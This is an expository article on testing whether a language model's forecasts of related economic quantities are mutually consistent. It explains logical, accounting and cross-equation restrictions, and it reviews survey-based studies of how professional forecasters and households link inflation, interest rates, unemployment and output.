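# Testing whether a language model's forecasts of related quantities come from one coherent model of the world

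## What related forecasts can reveal about a forecaster

Forecasts of related quantities can each look sensible but be inconsistent with one another. Inflation, unemployment, interest rates and output, for example, affect each other, and definitions tie some economic quantities together exactly. Economists have long used these relationships to study how professional forecasters and households understand the economy. Researchers have begun to do the same with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained on very large collections of text and can give a numerical answer to almost any question about the future. They are testing whether a model's forecasts come from one consistent picture of the world.

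Suppose a forecaster predicts that a country's real GDP, the quantity of goods and services it produces, will grow by 2% next year, and that the prices of those goods and services will also rise by 2%. The forecaster also predicts that nominal GDP, their value in cash, will grow by 6%. Each forecast is plausible on its own. But cash value is quantity times price, and 1.02 × 1.02 = 1.0404, so the first two forecasts imply nominal growth of about 4%. The three forecasts therefore can't all come from one coherent view of the economy. We can detect this inconsistency before the year's outcomes are known, though it doesn't show which forecast is wrong.

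### How a language model makes a forecast

A forecasting question needs a date and a rule for settling it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) includes a question, posed as of 1 July 2026, about whether the first estimate of UK GDP growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The model returns a probability between 0 and 1, and a statistical release on 13 August settles the question.

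Other questions call for a quantity. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, break the usual macroeconomic prompt into its parts: the current date, the target date, a cutoff date for the knowledge the model may use, the variable to forecast, and some facts about the economy. In one prompt, they set the current date to 15 May 2005, give the US central bank's interest rate as 3.0%, growth as 3.6% and inflation as 3.5%, and ask for the interest rate a year later. The language model Kimi-K2 answered 5.0%, with a paragraph of reasons. Competitive forecasting systems add steps such as searching the news, splitting the question into sub-questions and averaging over several models.

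Two measures of accuracy recur in this field. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast: if inflation comes in at 3.4% after a forecast of 3.0%, the error is +0.4 points. For probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who gives every event a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25, and one who gives a probability of 0.3 to an event that then happens scores 0.49 on that question.

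By these measures, the best systems are now very good. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in mid-2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison rests on extrapolation. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professionals finished the summer of 2026 ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the margin at 0.26 points per question, far too small to be significant.

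Accuracy scores don't show whether a language model's forecasts come from one coherent model of the world, because each score compares one forecast with one outcome. A probability of 0.3 for a single event is consistent with countless probability distributions, and an inflation forecast of 3% is consistent with countless models of the economy. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate sixteen US indicators, including GDP, consumer prices and the unemployment rate. Each indicator had its own prompt and an official release to check the estimate against. Perfect estimates would be consistent with each other because the outcomes are, but estimates that are only close to the outcomes may not be.

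To learn whether a model's answers share a source, a tester has to compare them without letting the model do so first. The standard precaution is separate-session elicitation, in which each question goes into a fresh conversation so that the model cannot fit one answer to another. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this method to mimic ordinary use, where questions come from different people. When they gave one model a panel of fourteen related questions in a single prompt, the inconsistencies between its answers almost vanished. A model that sees all the questions together can adjust its answers to make them consistent, which is a different skill from drawing them from a shared source.

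If a model with a search tool forecasts related quantities in separate sessions, it may find different articles in each, and conflicts between those articles may make its forecasts inconsistent. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) avoids this problem by showing a model the same newspaper articles for fourteen economic variables and changing only the name of the variable in the prompt.

### Three kinds of joint restriction

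A joint restriction is a condition that several forecasts must satisfy together. Different joint restrictions rest on different assumptions, so the implications of a violation depend on which restriction is violated.

A *logical restriction* follows from the rules of probability alone, so checking it requires no knowledge of politics or economics. The simplest is P(A) + P(not A) = 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that breaks this rule by putting 0.5 on Donald Trump's election as US president and 0.7 on the election of someone else. Other restrictions are inequalities. A candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote has also won by at least 1%, so the probability of the 1% margin must be at least as high as that of the 5% margin. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026)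 reports that forecasting systems commonly break even rules this elementary. A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution could produce all of them. Violating a logical restriction makes the set incoherent, and a bettor could then exploit the forecaster for a certain profit. Small violations deserve some tolerance, since a model may answer 48% on one run and 50% on the next.

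Logical restrictions can be very loose. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to inflation above 3% and 0.7 to unemployment above 5%. The probability of both must then be at least 0.3, because the two probabilities sum to 1.3, and at most 0.6, because both events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. At 0.3, the two events overlap as little as possible. At 0.42 they are independent, and at 0.6 high inflation always comes with high unemployment. Logic permits all three forecasts, even though they reflect conflicting views of the economy.

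An *accounting restriction* follows from the definitions of the quantities. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job, so the number of unemployed people equals the rate times the labour force. If a model forecasts a labour force of 170 million, a rate of 4.5% and 8.2 million unemployed, its forecasts are inconsistent, because 4.5% of 170 million is 7.65 million. Forecasts that are averages over many possible futures can differ slightly from this rule without being inconsistent, because the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages by the covariance of the two factors. But if the standard deviation is half a percentage point for the rate and one million people for the labour force, the covariance can explain at most 5,000 of the 550,000 extra people.

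A violation here means that the numbers do not describe a single state of affairs. The reason may be mundane: *Billions-Scale Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) explains that companies' sales forecasts can fail to add up because different teams own different parts of them. A forecaster can also come close to satisfying a rule without being taught it. *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (2026) describes a model that predicts whole sets of company accounts with no explicit instruction to make them balance. Its typical violation was 3.7% of the gross size of the amounts involved, and part of that came from the averaging effect just described.

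A *structural restriction* holds only if the forecaster uses a particular kind of model of how the quantities affect each other. Imagine a forecaster who thinks that four fifths of any excess of inflation over its target persists into the next year, and that the central bank sets its interest rate 1.5 points above normal for every point of excess. Inflation now stands 2 points above target. The forecaster should then predict an excess of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points next year and an interest rate 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4 points above normal. Written as equations, with π for excess inflation and i for the interest rate's distance from normal:

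next year's π = 0.8 × this year's π

next year's i = 1.2 × this year's π

The 1.2 must equal 1.5 × 0.8, so the coefficient in one equation determines the coefficient in the other. Economists call this a cross-equation restriction and developed tests of it on human forecasters.

Suppose the forecaster instead predicts 1.6 for inflation and 0.8 for the interest rate. These forecasts break the restriction, but a consistent forecaster who expects the central bank to move the interest rate by half a point for each point of inflation would give exactly those numbers. So a violation shows only that the forecasts don't fit the model being tested, and the tester may have chosen the wrong model. Forecasts for more scenarios can rule out more models. If the predicted response is half a point per point of inflation in one scenario and one and a half in another, no model with a fixed response fits both.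 Anyone who still thinks the forecasts come from a single model has to propose a more complicated one, such as one in which the central bank reacts only to large overshoots.

Kimi-K2's explanation of its 5.0% forecast includes a rule of this sort, drawn from the 1990s, that the central bank usually raises rates in quarter-point steps when growth is above about 3% and inflation is above roughly 2 to 2.5%. The rule may not have produced the forecast. If it did, the interest rate forecasts should shift with the inflation figures in the prompt, which a tester can check by changing those figures.

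### Two senses of "world model"

Andrews and Sarkar suspect that people who rely on a language model's forecasts implicitly trust that the forecasts come from a coherent world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn…*, collect uses of "world model" that range from an internal record of the current state of a board game to a full causal theory. They complain of heated debates in which it is unclear what people disagree about. In this field, the core idea is a single representation that a forecaster's answers come from.

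In the weaker sense, forecasts come from one model if some probability distribution fits all of them. This is the same condition as coherence. It describes the answers and leaves open whether anything inside the forecaster corresponds to the distribution. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every position in tic-tac-toe without error, and that it seems unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game.

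In the stronger sense, a world model is causal and can also answer "what if we changed this?", which a distribution over observed events can't settle by itself. For example, two forecasters might both assign probability 0.4 to a credit boom and a house-price boom occurring together, 0.4 to neither occurring, and 0.1 to each occurring alone. The first thinks that credit drives prices, so a credit boom, which has probability 0.5, raises the chance of a price boom from 0.2 to 0.8. The second thinks that prices drive credit, with the same numbers the other way round. If a regulator prevented the credit boom, the first forecaster would put the chance of a price boom at 0.2, and the second would leave it at 0.5.

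| Probability of | If credit drives prices | If prices drive credit |
|---|---|---|
| both booms | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| a price boom | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a price boom, after seeing no credit boom | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| a price boom, after a regulator blocks the credit boom | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The forecasters agree on everything anyone could observe without intervening and disagree only about the intervention. Logical restrictions on the first three rows therefore cannot tell them apart, however many questions a tester adds. Structural restrictions come closer because they derive from claims about what affects what, but they too can fail to tell forecasters apart. In the central-bank example, someone who had merely noticed that interest rates move one and a half times as far as inflation would satisfy the restriction just as well as someone who understood the bank's reaction.

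Forecasts about interventions are hard to check because the real world cannot show both the result of an intervention and what would have happened without it, as Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) note in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They therefore use simulated worlds, where they can rerun an epidemic with and without vaccination, and they separate questions about learning a fact from questions about changing one. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found that seven language models gave probabilities that summed almost exactly to 1 over a set of alternatives, but it also records two answers, both on the same item, that treated an intervention as an observation.

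### Answers assembled one question at a time

A forecaster without a single world model might build each answer from whatever associations the question brings up. It might forecast inflation of 2 or 3% because those figures are common in text about inflation, and unemployment of 4 or 5% based on other text. Each forecast is plausible on its own, but nothing ensures that the two are consistent with each other.

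A language model that makes each forecast by a separate association with text it has read could still be accurate, since much of that text reports the considered views of people who did use models. It could even pass many joint tests. Central banks publish forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment that their staff have already reconciled, and a language model that reproduced those numbers one at a time would be consistent without doing the reasoning behind them. To distinguish such a forecaster from one that uses a single model of the world, a tester can reword the questions or combine quantities that few writers discuss together. Forecasts from a single model should stay consistent under these changes, but there is no reason to expect this of forecasts made by separate associations.

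Direct evidence that accurate prediction can coexist with piecemeal rules comes from physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted trajectories well, including those in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. One law of gravity governed every orbit in the data, but the network's forces followed a nonsensical law that differed for each slice of the data. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had acquired "piecemeal heuristics rather than a compact world model". A network trained only on orbits is very different from a language model trained on economics textbooks, so the result shows only that such coexistence is possible.

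Inconsistent answers also do not prove that a language model forecasts without a coherent model of the world. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) raises the question of whether a language model's beliefs belong to the underlying model, one conversation with it, or a persona it adopts. Its experiments show that a model's stated beliefs shift as it reasons through a question. Two sessions could therefore each be consistent and still contradict each other. Someone who has to act on both answers would have as much trouble with that contradiction as if neither session had a coherent model behind it.

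### Why test without outcomes

Accuracy is hard to measure for questions about the distant future, which are often the most important ones, because they resolve too late to help anyone choose a forecaster today. Joint restrictions can be checked before the questions resolve, and Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts that resolve only in 2028. These restrictions would be of interest even if accuracy were easy to measure.

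A model can be tested quickly on past events, but the test is fair only if they happened after its training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain nothing. The model may already know the outcomes of earlier events. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), a measure of memorised outcomes stayed well above zero for the years covered by one model's training data and fell to almost nothing in the year after its cutoff. However, developers' stated cutoffs are not fully reliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) obtained details of a November 2023 meeting from a model with an official cutoff in October, although they allow that it may have guessed.

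Telling a model to ignore its prior knowledge does not seem to work. Eliseev and Seleznev gave three models identical economic figures under a real past date and under a fictitious date in 2030, and told them not to use any knowledge from the three years before the real date. A model that followed this instruction should produce the same spread of forecasts in both cases. None of the three did, although they acknowledge that a model could also fail because it is sensitive to the date itself.

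Joint restrictions can be tested without knowing the outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar, for example, applied theirs to forecasts of stock returns two, five and ten years ahead. But passing such a test does not show that forecasts are accurate. A forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%, for instance, is perfectly coherent. *Investor's Last Exam* (2026) reports a milder case, in which three AI systems earned full marks for the supporting analysis in a forecast for the carmaker Tesla but missed on deliveries, revenue and profit margin.

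Memorisation is also a hazard here, because outcomes always satisfy the logical and accounting restrictions. A model that had memorised the outcomes would pass those tests perfectly. Even a test that doesn't compare forecasts with outcomes should therefore use questions about events after the training cutoff.

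## Professional forecasters tested against economic theory

Professional economists have answered the US Survey of Professional Forecasters every quarter since 1968, predicting quantities such as output, inflation, unemployment and interest rates. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs the survey. Each respondent forecasts many quantities at once, so researchers can check whether one person's forecasts are consistent with the relationships an economic theory implies.

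### Deriving a restriction by hand

Write π(t) for the gap between this year's inflation and its long-run average, and suppose that a fixed share ρ of the gap survives into the next year:

π(t+1) = ρπ(t) + noise

Nobody can predict the noise, so the best forecast of next year's gap is ρπ(t). Now add a theory of interest rates. Lenders care about what their money will buy, and suppose they require the same return every year after allowing for inflation. The interest rate then equals a constant, c, plus the inflation gap they expect:

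i(t) = c + expected π(t+1)

The constant is the required return plus average inflation. Substituting ρπ(t) for the expected gap gives:

i(t) = c + ρπ(t)

So the coefficient on current inflation in the interest-rate equation must equal the ρ in the inflation forecast, a requirement called the cross-equation restriction.

Suppose inflation averages 2%, lenders require 1 percentage point above expected inflation, and ρ is 0.6. Inflation is now 5%, which is 3 points above average. Next year's gap should be 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points, so expected inflation is 3.8% and the interest rate should be 4.8%. Someone who forecasts 3.8% inflation but a 4.2% interest rate is using 0.6 in one equation and 0.4 in the other. To run the test, a researcher collects pairs of inflation and interest rate forecasts over many quarters, estimates the two coefficients, and checks whether they differ by more than chance would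 produce.

The test depends heavily on the required return being constant. Iovino (2025) writes the relation, known as the Fisher equation, as i = r + expected inflation, where i is the interest rate and r is the real interest rate that people expect. In that form it is an accounting restriction, because r is defined as the interest rate minus expected inflation. It becomes a structural restriction only with an assumption about how r behaves. Higher expected inflation leaves r unchanged in models where firms change their prices freely, but r moves too in models where prices adjust slowly, partly because the central bank reacts. If r falls by 0.2 points for each point of the inflation gap, the coefficient in the interest-rate equation is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the forecaster who said 4.2% was consistent. If the tester allows r to respond by any amount, the test cannot detect inconsistency, because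 some response will reconcile any two coefficients.

### Testing forecasts against outcomes

A more general test comes from Mishkin (1983), in *An Integrated View of Tests of Rationality…*, a chapter based on joint work with Andrew Abel. Let X(t) be the outcome, and let Z(t−1) be a list of facts that forecasters could have known beforehand. The researcher runs two regressions:

X(t) = Z(t−1)γ + error

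forecast of X(t) = Z(t−1)γ* + error

The coefficients γ describe the actual law of motion, the rule by which today's variables produce tomorrow's. The coefficients γ* describe the perceived law of motion, which is what the forecaster believes that rule to be. Under rational expectations, the hypothesis that forecasters make the best possible use of what they know, γ and γ* are equal.

Subtracting one regression from the other gives a regression of the forecast error on Z(t−1), with an estimated coefficient of exactly γ − γ*. So the two sets of coefficients match only if earlier information doesn't predict the errors. Suppose 0.6 of an inflation gap persists, but forecasters behave as if only 0.4 does. After a gap of 3 points, they predict 1.2 and the outcome averages 1.8, so the average error is 0.6, which is 0.2 × 3. Anyone who noticed this pattern could have improved the forecasts.

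The tester doesn't need to know everything the forecasters knew. Leaving a relevant variable out of Z distorts both γ and γ*, but if the forecasters are rational, it distorts them equally, so the difference stays at zero. Passing the test is less informative than failing it. In Mishkin's example, forecasters misuse a variable that the tester left out and that is uncorrelated with the included variables. The estimated difference is then zero, and more data won't reveal the mistake.

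Professional forecasts often fail tests of this kind. In *Learning About the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) describe them as biased, with errors that can be predicted from the forecasters' own earlier revisions. But such a failure is little evidence of whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. Someone who wrongly uses 0.4 for both inflation and interest rates has predictable errors but a consistent model. Comparing the forecasts with each other is a more useful way to find out whether a forecaster has one model.

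When no survey exists, economists infer expectations from market prices, which makes the test harder to interpret. Mishkin's version assumes that a share's return departs from its normal level only when news is unexpected. The researcher estimates which expectations would make the observed returns fit that assumption, then compares those expectations with the best available forecasts. A mismatch could mean that investors form poor expectations, or that the assumption about normal returns is wrong.

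Some mistakes also cancel out. With two economic variables and two predictors, rational expectations imply four equalities between coefficients, but returns on one security can test only two combinations of them. For example, investors might overstate the response of inflation to one predictor by 0.2 and understate the response of output to the same predictor by 0.2. If surprises in inflation and output move returns equally, these mistakes offset each other and the investors pass the test.

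### Interest rates, inflation and consumption

Forecast surveys avoid the need to infer expectations from prices, so a researcher can apply a theory directly to what people wrote down. One such theory concerns saving. A household that spends less today can lend the money and spend more next year, and it will shift spending between the two years until it no longer gains by doing so. The resulting condition, called the consumption Euler equation, has this approximate form:

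interest rate = δ + expected inflation + σ × expected consumption growth

Here δ measures impatience and σ, which is positive, measures how much the household dislikes uneven spending. If both equal 1, a forecaster who expects 2% inflation and 2% consumption growth should expect an interest rate of 5%.

Yetman and Smith, in *The Curse of Irving Fisher (Professional Forecasters' Version)*, tested this link on forecasts of US interest rates, inflation and consumption made since 1981. They used every individual's forecast instead of the median. Medians can break a restriction that every forecaster obeys, because the median for each variable may come from a different person. Take three forecasters who all use the equation above with δ and σ equal to 1:

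| | Inflation | Consumption growth | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Forecaster B | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Forecaster C | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Median | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The median forecasts for inflation and consumption growth imply an interest rate of 4%, but the median interest rate is 5%.

Using individual forecasts at several horizons also supplies far more data. Yetman and Smith had 14,727 observations, compared with 107 if they had used one per quarter. They found a significant negative relationship between consumption growth and interest rates, the opposite of what the equation requires. The published version, *Estimating Dynamic Euler Equations with Multivariate Professional Forecasts* (Smith and Yetman, 2013), uses 3,400 observations. It reports clear evidence that forecasters link interest rates to expected inflation, as in the Fisher equation, but only mixed evidence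 that they link real interest rates to consumption growth. In both versions, the number of observations overstates how much independent information the data contain, because people who fill in the survey in the same quarter have read the same news.

Central bank policy is another reason for interest rates and inflation to move together. Under a Taylor rule, the central bank raises its interest rate when inflation rises and lowers it when the economy weakens. Carvalho and Nechio (2014), in *Do People Understand Monetary Policy?*, checked whether forecasts follow this pattern. For the professional survey, they regressed the expected change in the interest rate on the expected changes in inflation and unemployment. The result depended on whether they used headline inflation, which covers all consumer prices, or core inflation, which leaves out food and energy.

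| Forecasts made in | Inflation measure | Coefficient on inflation | Coefficient on unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2007 | headline | 0.06 | −0.81 |
| 2007 | headline | −0.13 | −0.87 |
| 2007 | core | 0.67 | −0.55 |

The expected link appears with core inflation but not with headline inflation, for which neither coefficient differs significantly from zero. A tester who had only the headline figures might conclude that professionals think the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, ignores inflation. But Federal Reserve officials had been saying that core inflation was the better guide to underlying trends, so the forecasters may well have understood policy better than the headline results suggest. The evidence for core inflation is limited to 158 forecasts, all from one year.

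Carvalho and Nechio mainly studied ordinary households. Interviewers for the University of Michigan's survey interview about 500 of them each month, asking whether interest rates and unemployment will go up, go down or stay the same, and what will happen to prices. Because the answers mostly give directions rather than amounts, Carvalho and Nechio compared groups of households. Among those that expected higher unemployment, for example, households that expected inflation to rise were 14 percentage points more likely to predict higher interest rates than households that expected it to fall. All four comparisons involving inflation fitted the Taylor rule, but only one of the four involving unemployment did. Among people with college degrees, all four unemployment comparisons fitted when the labour market was weak, and none did when it was tight.

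These households may simply believe, as in the Fisher equation, that interest rates rise with expected inflation, without thinking about the central bank. To separate the two explanations, Carvalho and Nechio looked at January 2002 to June 2006, when the Federal Reserve arguably held rates below what a Taylor rule would imply, and at a shorter period within it. Someone relying on the Fisher equation has no reason to answer differently in those years. Among college-educated households, the link between inflation and interest rates mostly weakened, and only one of eight comparisons stayed significant at the 5% level. But short samples often give weak results, and results this weak turned up between 15% and 43% of the time in earlier periods of the same lengths, depending on the length and the significance level. The evidence therefore favours the Taylor rule explanation but is not conclusive.

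A forecaster who knows the central bank's rule perfectly can still fail the test. Carvalho and Nechio applied the test to data from a simulated economy in which the central bank follows a Taylor rule, with occasional rate changes that the rule doesn't explain. With shocks of realistic size, higher unemployment went with lower interest rates, as expected. When they raised the variance of the shocks tenfold, the sign reversed because of reverse causation. If the central bank raises rates for reasons outside the rule, unemployment rises afterwards, and the two move up together. The same reversal appears in households' answers from 1978 to 1987, a period that includes the Federal Reserve's abrupt campaign against high inflation. How forecasts should move together therefore depends on both the central bank's rule and the shocks the forecaster has in mind.

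### Output, unemployment and the long-run ratios

Okun's law is the simpler regularity that unemployment tends to fall when output grows quickly and rise when it grows slowly. In *Do Forecasters Believe in Okun's Law?*, Ball, Jalles and Loungani (2015) found the same relationship in Consensus Economics forecasts for nine advanced countries from 1989 onwards, and it was about as strong as in the actual data. When forecasters revised growth up, they also tended to revise unemployment down.

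The forecasters clearly pass this test, but Okun's law is a well-known correlation, and a forecaster can reproduce it without any view about why it holds. Survey participants also predict the components of output by various methods and then adjust the results to make them consistent, according to a 1993 study by Zarnowitz and Braun cited in Clements (2016), *Long-Run Restrictions and Survey Forecasts of Output, Consumption and Investment*. The consistency of their forecasts may therefore partly reflect this adjustment. A language model that sees a whole panel of questions in one prompt can adjust its answers in the same way.

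Restrictions on long-run behaviour are harder to satisfy from memory or with a quick check. In the standard theory of growth, output, consumption and investment share one long-run trend. Each tends to rise over time without returning to a fixed level, but the ratios of consumption and investment to output keep returning to their averages. Economists call such series cointegrated. If forecasters believe the theory, their forecasts should be cointegrated too.

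Kuang, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast Disagreement about Long-run Macroeconomic Relationships*, tested this on the US survey from 1981 to 2018. In the actual data, the ratio of consumption to output returned to its average, and the evidence for investment was weaker but pointed the same way. The median forecasts failed the tests at every horizon from one to four quarters. In one test of the consumption ratio, the statistic had to be below −2.58 to count as even weak evidence of cointegration, and the forecasts produced values between −1.59 and −1.78. Most individual forecasters and the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts also failed.

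The result is odd, and it may not mean that most professionals ignore long-run theory. A forecast of consumption a year from now is roughly the latest published figure plus a year's expected growth, so the ratio of two such forecasts should behave much like the ratio in the data. If one ratio returns to its average and the other doesn't, the difference must come from the single year of predicted growth, from later revisions to the figures forecasters started from, or from the limited power of the tests. Kuang and colleagues used several tests to guard against low power, but revisions to the data could still matter.

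Clements instead imposed the restriction on the median forecasts to see whether they became more accurate. The method changes the forecasts as little as possible and moves the more variable quantity further. Suppose forecasters expect consumption to grow by 2% and output by 3%, while the theory requires equal growth. If the variance of output growth is three times that of consumption growth and the two are independent, both forecasts become 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25%. Clements's main version allowed for faster technical progress in durable goods, so that in the long run consumption grows 0.95 times as fast as output and investment 1.35 times as fast.

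Imposing the restriction made no statistically significant difference to the accuracy of growth-rate forecasts, as we'd expect if the forecasts already obeyed it or if it hardly affects growth over a year. The effects were larger for the relationships between levels. Imposing the restriction improved forecasts of consumption relative to output but made forecasts of investment relative to output significantly worse.

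Forecasters might still share a model even if it isn't the textbook one. Clements (2015), in *Forecasters' Disagreement about How the Economy Operates*, looked for a shared model in the pattern of their disagreements, using a distance from the average that accounts for how forecasts usually move together. Suppose forecasts of output growth and consumption growth have a correlation of 0.9 across forecasters, and each has a standard deviation of one point. A forecaster who is one point above the average on both is at a distance of √(2/1.9), or about 1.0. One who is a point above on output and a point below on consumption is at √(2/0.1), or about 4.5, although each forecast is just as far from the average. The distance is larger because the second forecaster disagrees about how the economy works as well as about where it is heading.

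Across 92 quarterly surveys from 1990 to 2013, Clements found that forecasters agreed fairly closely on how growth in output, consumption and investment are related, but showed little sign of a shared belief in a long-run equilibrium. Most forecasters also failed tests of whether they had made the best use of their information, though Clements found no evidence that they failed because they neglected long-run relationships.

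### Restrictions across horizons

A model also links forecasts of the same variable at different dates. If a fraction ρ of an inflation gap persists each year, the gap forecast for h years ahead is ρ^h times today's gap, so today's gap and the one-year forecast determine all the others. If ρ is 0.6, for example, a forecaster who expects a 3-point gap to shrink to 1.8 points next year should expect 1.08 points the year after.

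With several variables, the single number ρ becomes a table of coefficients, the matrix Â, which describes the perceived law of motion. Let u be the gap between unemployment and its normal level, and suppose a forecaster believes that:

next year's π = 0.6π − 0.3u

next year's u = 0.8u

Applying the rule twice gives the two-year forecasts:

π in two years = 0.36π − 0.42u

u in two years = 0.64u

The −0.42 is the sum of two effects. High unemployment lowers inflation next year, and 0.6 of that reduction persists into the following year, which gives −0.18. Unemployment also stays high next year and lowers inflation again, which gives −0.24. News that raises unemployment by one point should therefore lower the two-year inflation forecast by 0.42 points. A forecaster who predicts inflation from past inflation alone would not change that forecast.

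In *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?*, Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2025) studied individual forecasts of 16 US variables that the Blue Chip Economic Indicators survey collected between 1998 and 2016. The horizons ranged from one quarter ahead to a period six to eleven years ahead. For most variables, changes in forecasters' long-run forecasts were related not only to revisions in their short-run forecasts of the same variable, but also to revisions in their short-run forecasts of output, inflation, unemployment and interest rates. Crump and colleagues take this as strong evidence that forecasters don't use a separate model for each variable.

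They explain the revisions with a model in which every variable has a slow-moving trend and a temporary cycle, neither of which forecasters can observe directly. When inflation is higher than expected, the forecaster must judge how much of the surprise will last. Suppose a one-point surprise raises the estimated trend by 0.1 and the estimated cycle by 0.5, and 60% of the cycle persists each year. The one-year forecast then rises by 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 points. Ten years out, the cycle has almost vanished, so the forecast rises by only about 0.1. Long-run forecasts therefore keep moving even though the forecaster's method stays the same. The model also explains why the person with the highest growth forecast for next quarter often doesn't have the highest long-run forecast, because the cycle dominates short-run forecasts but fades at longer horizons, leaving mostly the trend.

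Correlated revisions are weaker evidence of a single Â than matching coefficients are. Crump and colleagues show that information about one variable enters the forecasts of others, and they deliberately avoid assuming that the forecasters are rational or have the right law of motion. But revisions would also be correlated if a forecaster lowered every number after a bad employment report by whatever amount felt right. To show that a single Â produced the forecasts, a researcher would have to check that the same coefficients account for the one-year and two-year responses, as −0.3 and −0.42 do above.

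### What a rejection can mean

All these tests face what economists call the joint-hypothesis problem. A structural restriction follows from several assumptions, so a violation shows that at least one of them is false but not which one. *Rationality, specification tests, and macroeconomic models* (1983) argues that economists should treat tests of cross-equation restrictions partly as checks on the model's specification, because changing how a model describes its outside influences can change the result. The Taylor rule test, for example, gave the opposite result for the same professional forecasters when core inflation replaced headline inflation.

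A forecaster's incentives can also cause a violation. Tests usually assume that people report the average of the outcomes they think possible, weighted by probability, which minimises their expected squared error. If an economist's clients complain three times as much about a forecast that is too low as about one that is too high by the same amount, the best forecast is instead the number that the economist thinks inflation has a 75% chance of staying below. If the economist's uncertainty follows a bell curve, this number is 0.67 standard deviations above the average.

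A constant upward shift would leave the coefficients alone. The trouble comes if inflation is harder to predict when it is high. Let the standard deviation be 1 point when inflation is at its average, plus 0.2 points for each point of the gap. With ρ equal to 0.6, the economist reports:

0.6π + 0.67 × (1 + 0.2π) ≈ 0.67 + 0.73π

The same economist still uses a coefficient of 0.6 when forecasting an interest rate, having no reason to shade that answer. Because the coefficients differ, the test wrongly rejects the hypothesis that the economist's forecasts come from a single model. Survey organisers can reduce this risk by asking explicitly for the average, or for probabilities over a range of outcomes.

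Working out in advance what pattern of violations each explanation would produce can help researchers tell them apart. If forecasters shade their forecasts to guard against uncertainty, they should shade less at short horizons, where there is less uncertainty, and the two coefficients should move closer together. If the cause is a required return that varies with inflation, the mismatch need not shrink as uncertainty falls. If the forecaster has no single model, the mismatch may vary across pairs of variables in ways that neither of the other explanations accounts for.

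## How households link inflation and unemployment

US households who expect more inflation also tend to expect more unemployment. Professional forecasters don't make this link, and since about 2000 inflation and unemployment have tended to move in opposite directions. Hou and Wang (2025) tested possible explanations for the households' link in *Uncovering Subjective Models from Survey Expectations* by working out what pattern of forecast errors each would produce and looking for those patterns in survey data.

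### One correlation, several explanations

The table gives the correlation between average expected inflation and the average expected change in unemployment. The household figures come from the University of Michigan's survey.

| | 1984–2023 | 1981–2018 | 1990–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Professionals | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Actual outcomes | −0.32 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

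The household correlations are modest, and the first is significant only at the 10% level. The link is clearer in individual answers. Kamdar and Ray (2024), in *Attention-Driven Sentiment and the Business Cycle*, found that, compared with people who expected no change in unemployment, those who expected it to rise forecast inflation 1.3 percentage points higher, and those who expected it to fall forecast inflation 0.7 points lower. The pattern held for rich and poor, for people with and without degrees, and across generations. Professionals showed the opposite pattern, with expectations of higher unemployment accompanying forecasts of lower inflation.

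Some people may be gloomy about everything. The Michigan survey interviews some respondents twice, six months apart, so Kamdar and Ray could remove the effect of permanent gloominess by comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones. The gap between those expecting unemployment to rise and those expecting it to fall shrank from 2 points to 0.7. Temporary gloominess could still explain the remaining gap.

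Suppose a household raises its forecasts of inflation and unemployment in the same month. It may have read that the economy is in trouble and taken this as news about both prices and jobs, which is a mixed signal. It may have heard separate reports on prices and jobs that both happened to be too gloomy, in which case the signals have correlated noise. Or it may have heard only about prices and believe that inflation raises unemployment. The forecasts rise together because of the signals in the first two cases and because of the household's model in the third, so the correlation alone can't show that households have a model linking inflation and unemployment.

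### The noisy-information model

To separate these explanations, Hou and Wang use a noisy-information model, in which forecasters see the state of the economy only through imperfect signals. Let L(t) be a list of two numbers for quarter t: inflation, π, and the change in the unemployment rate, u. The economy follows

L(t+1) = A L(t) + w(t+1)

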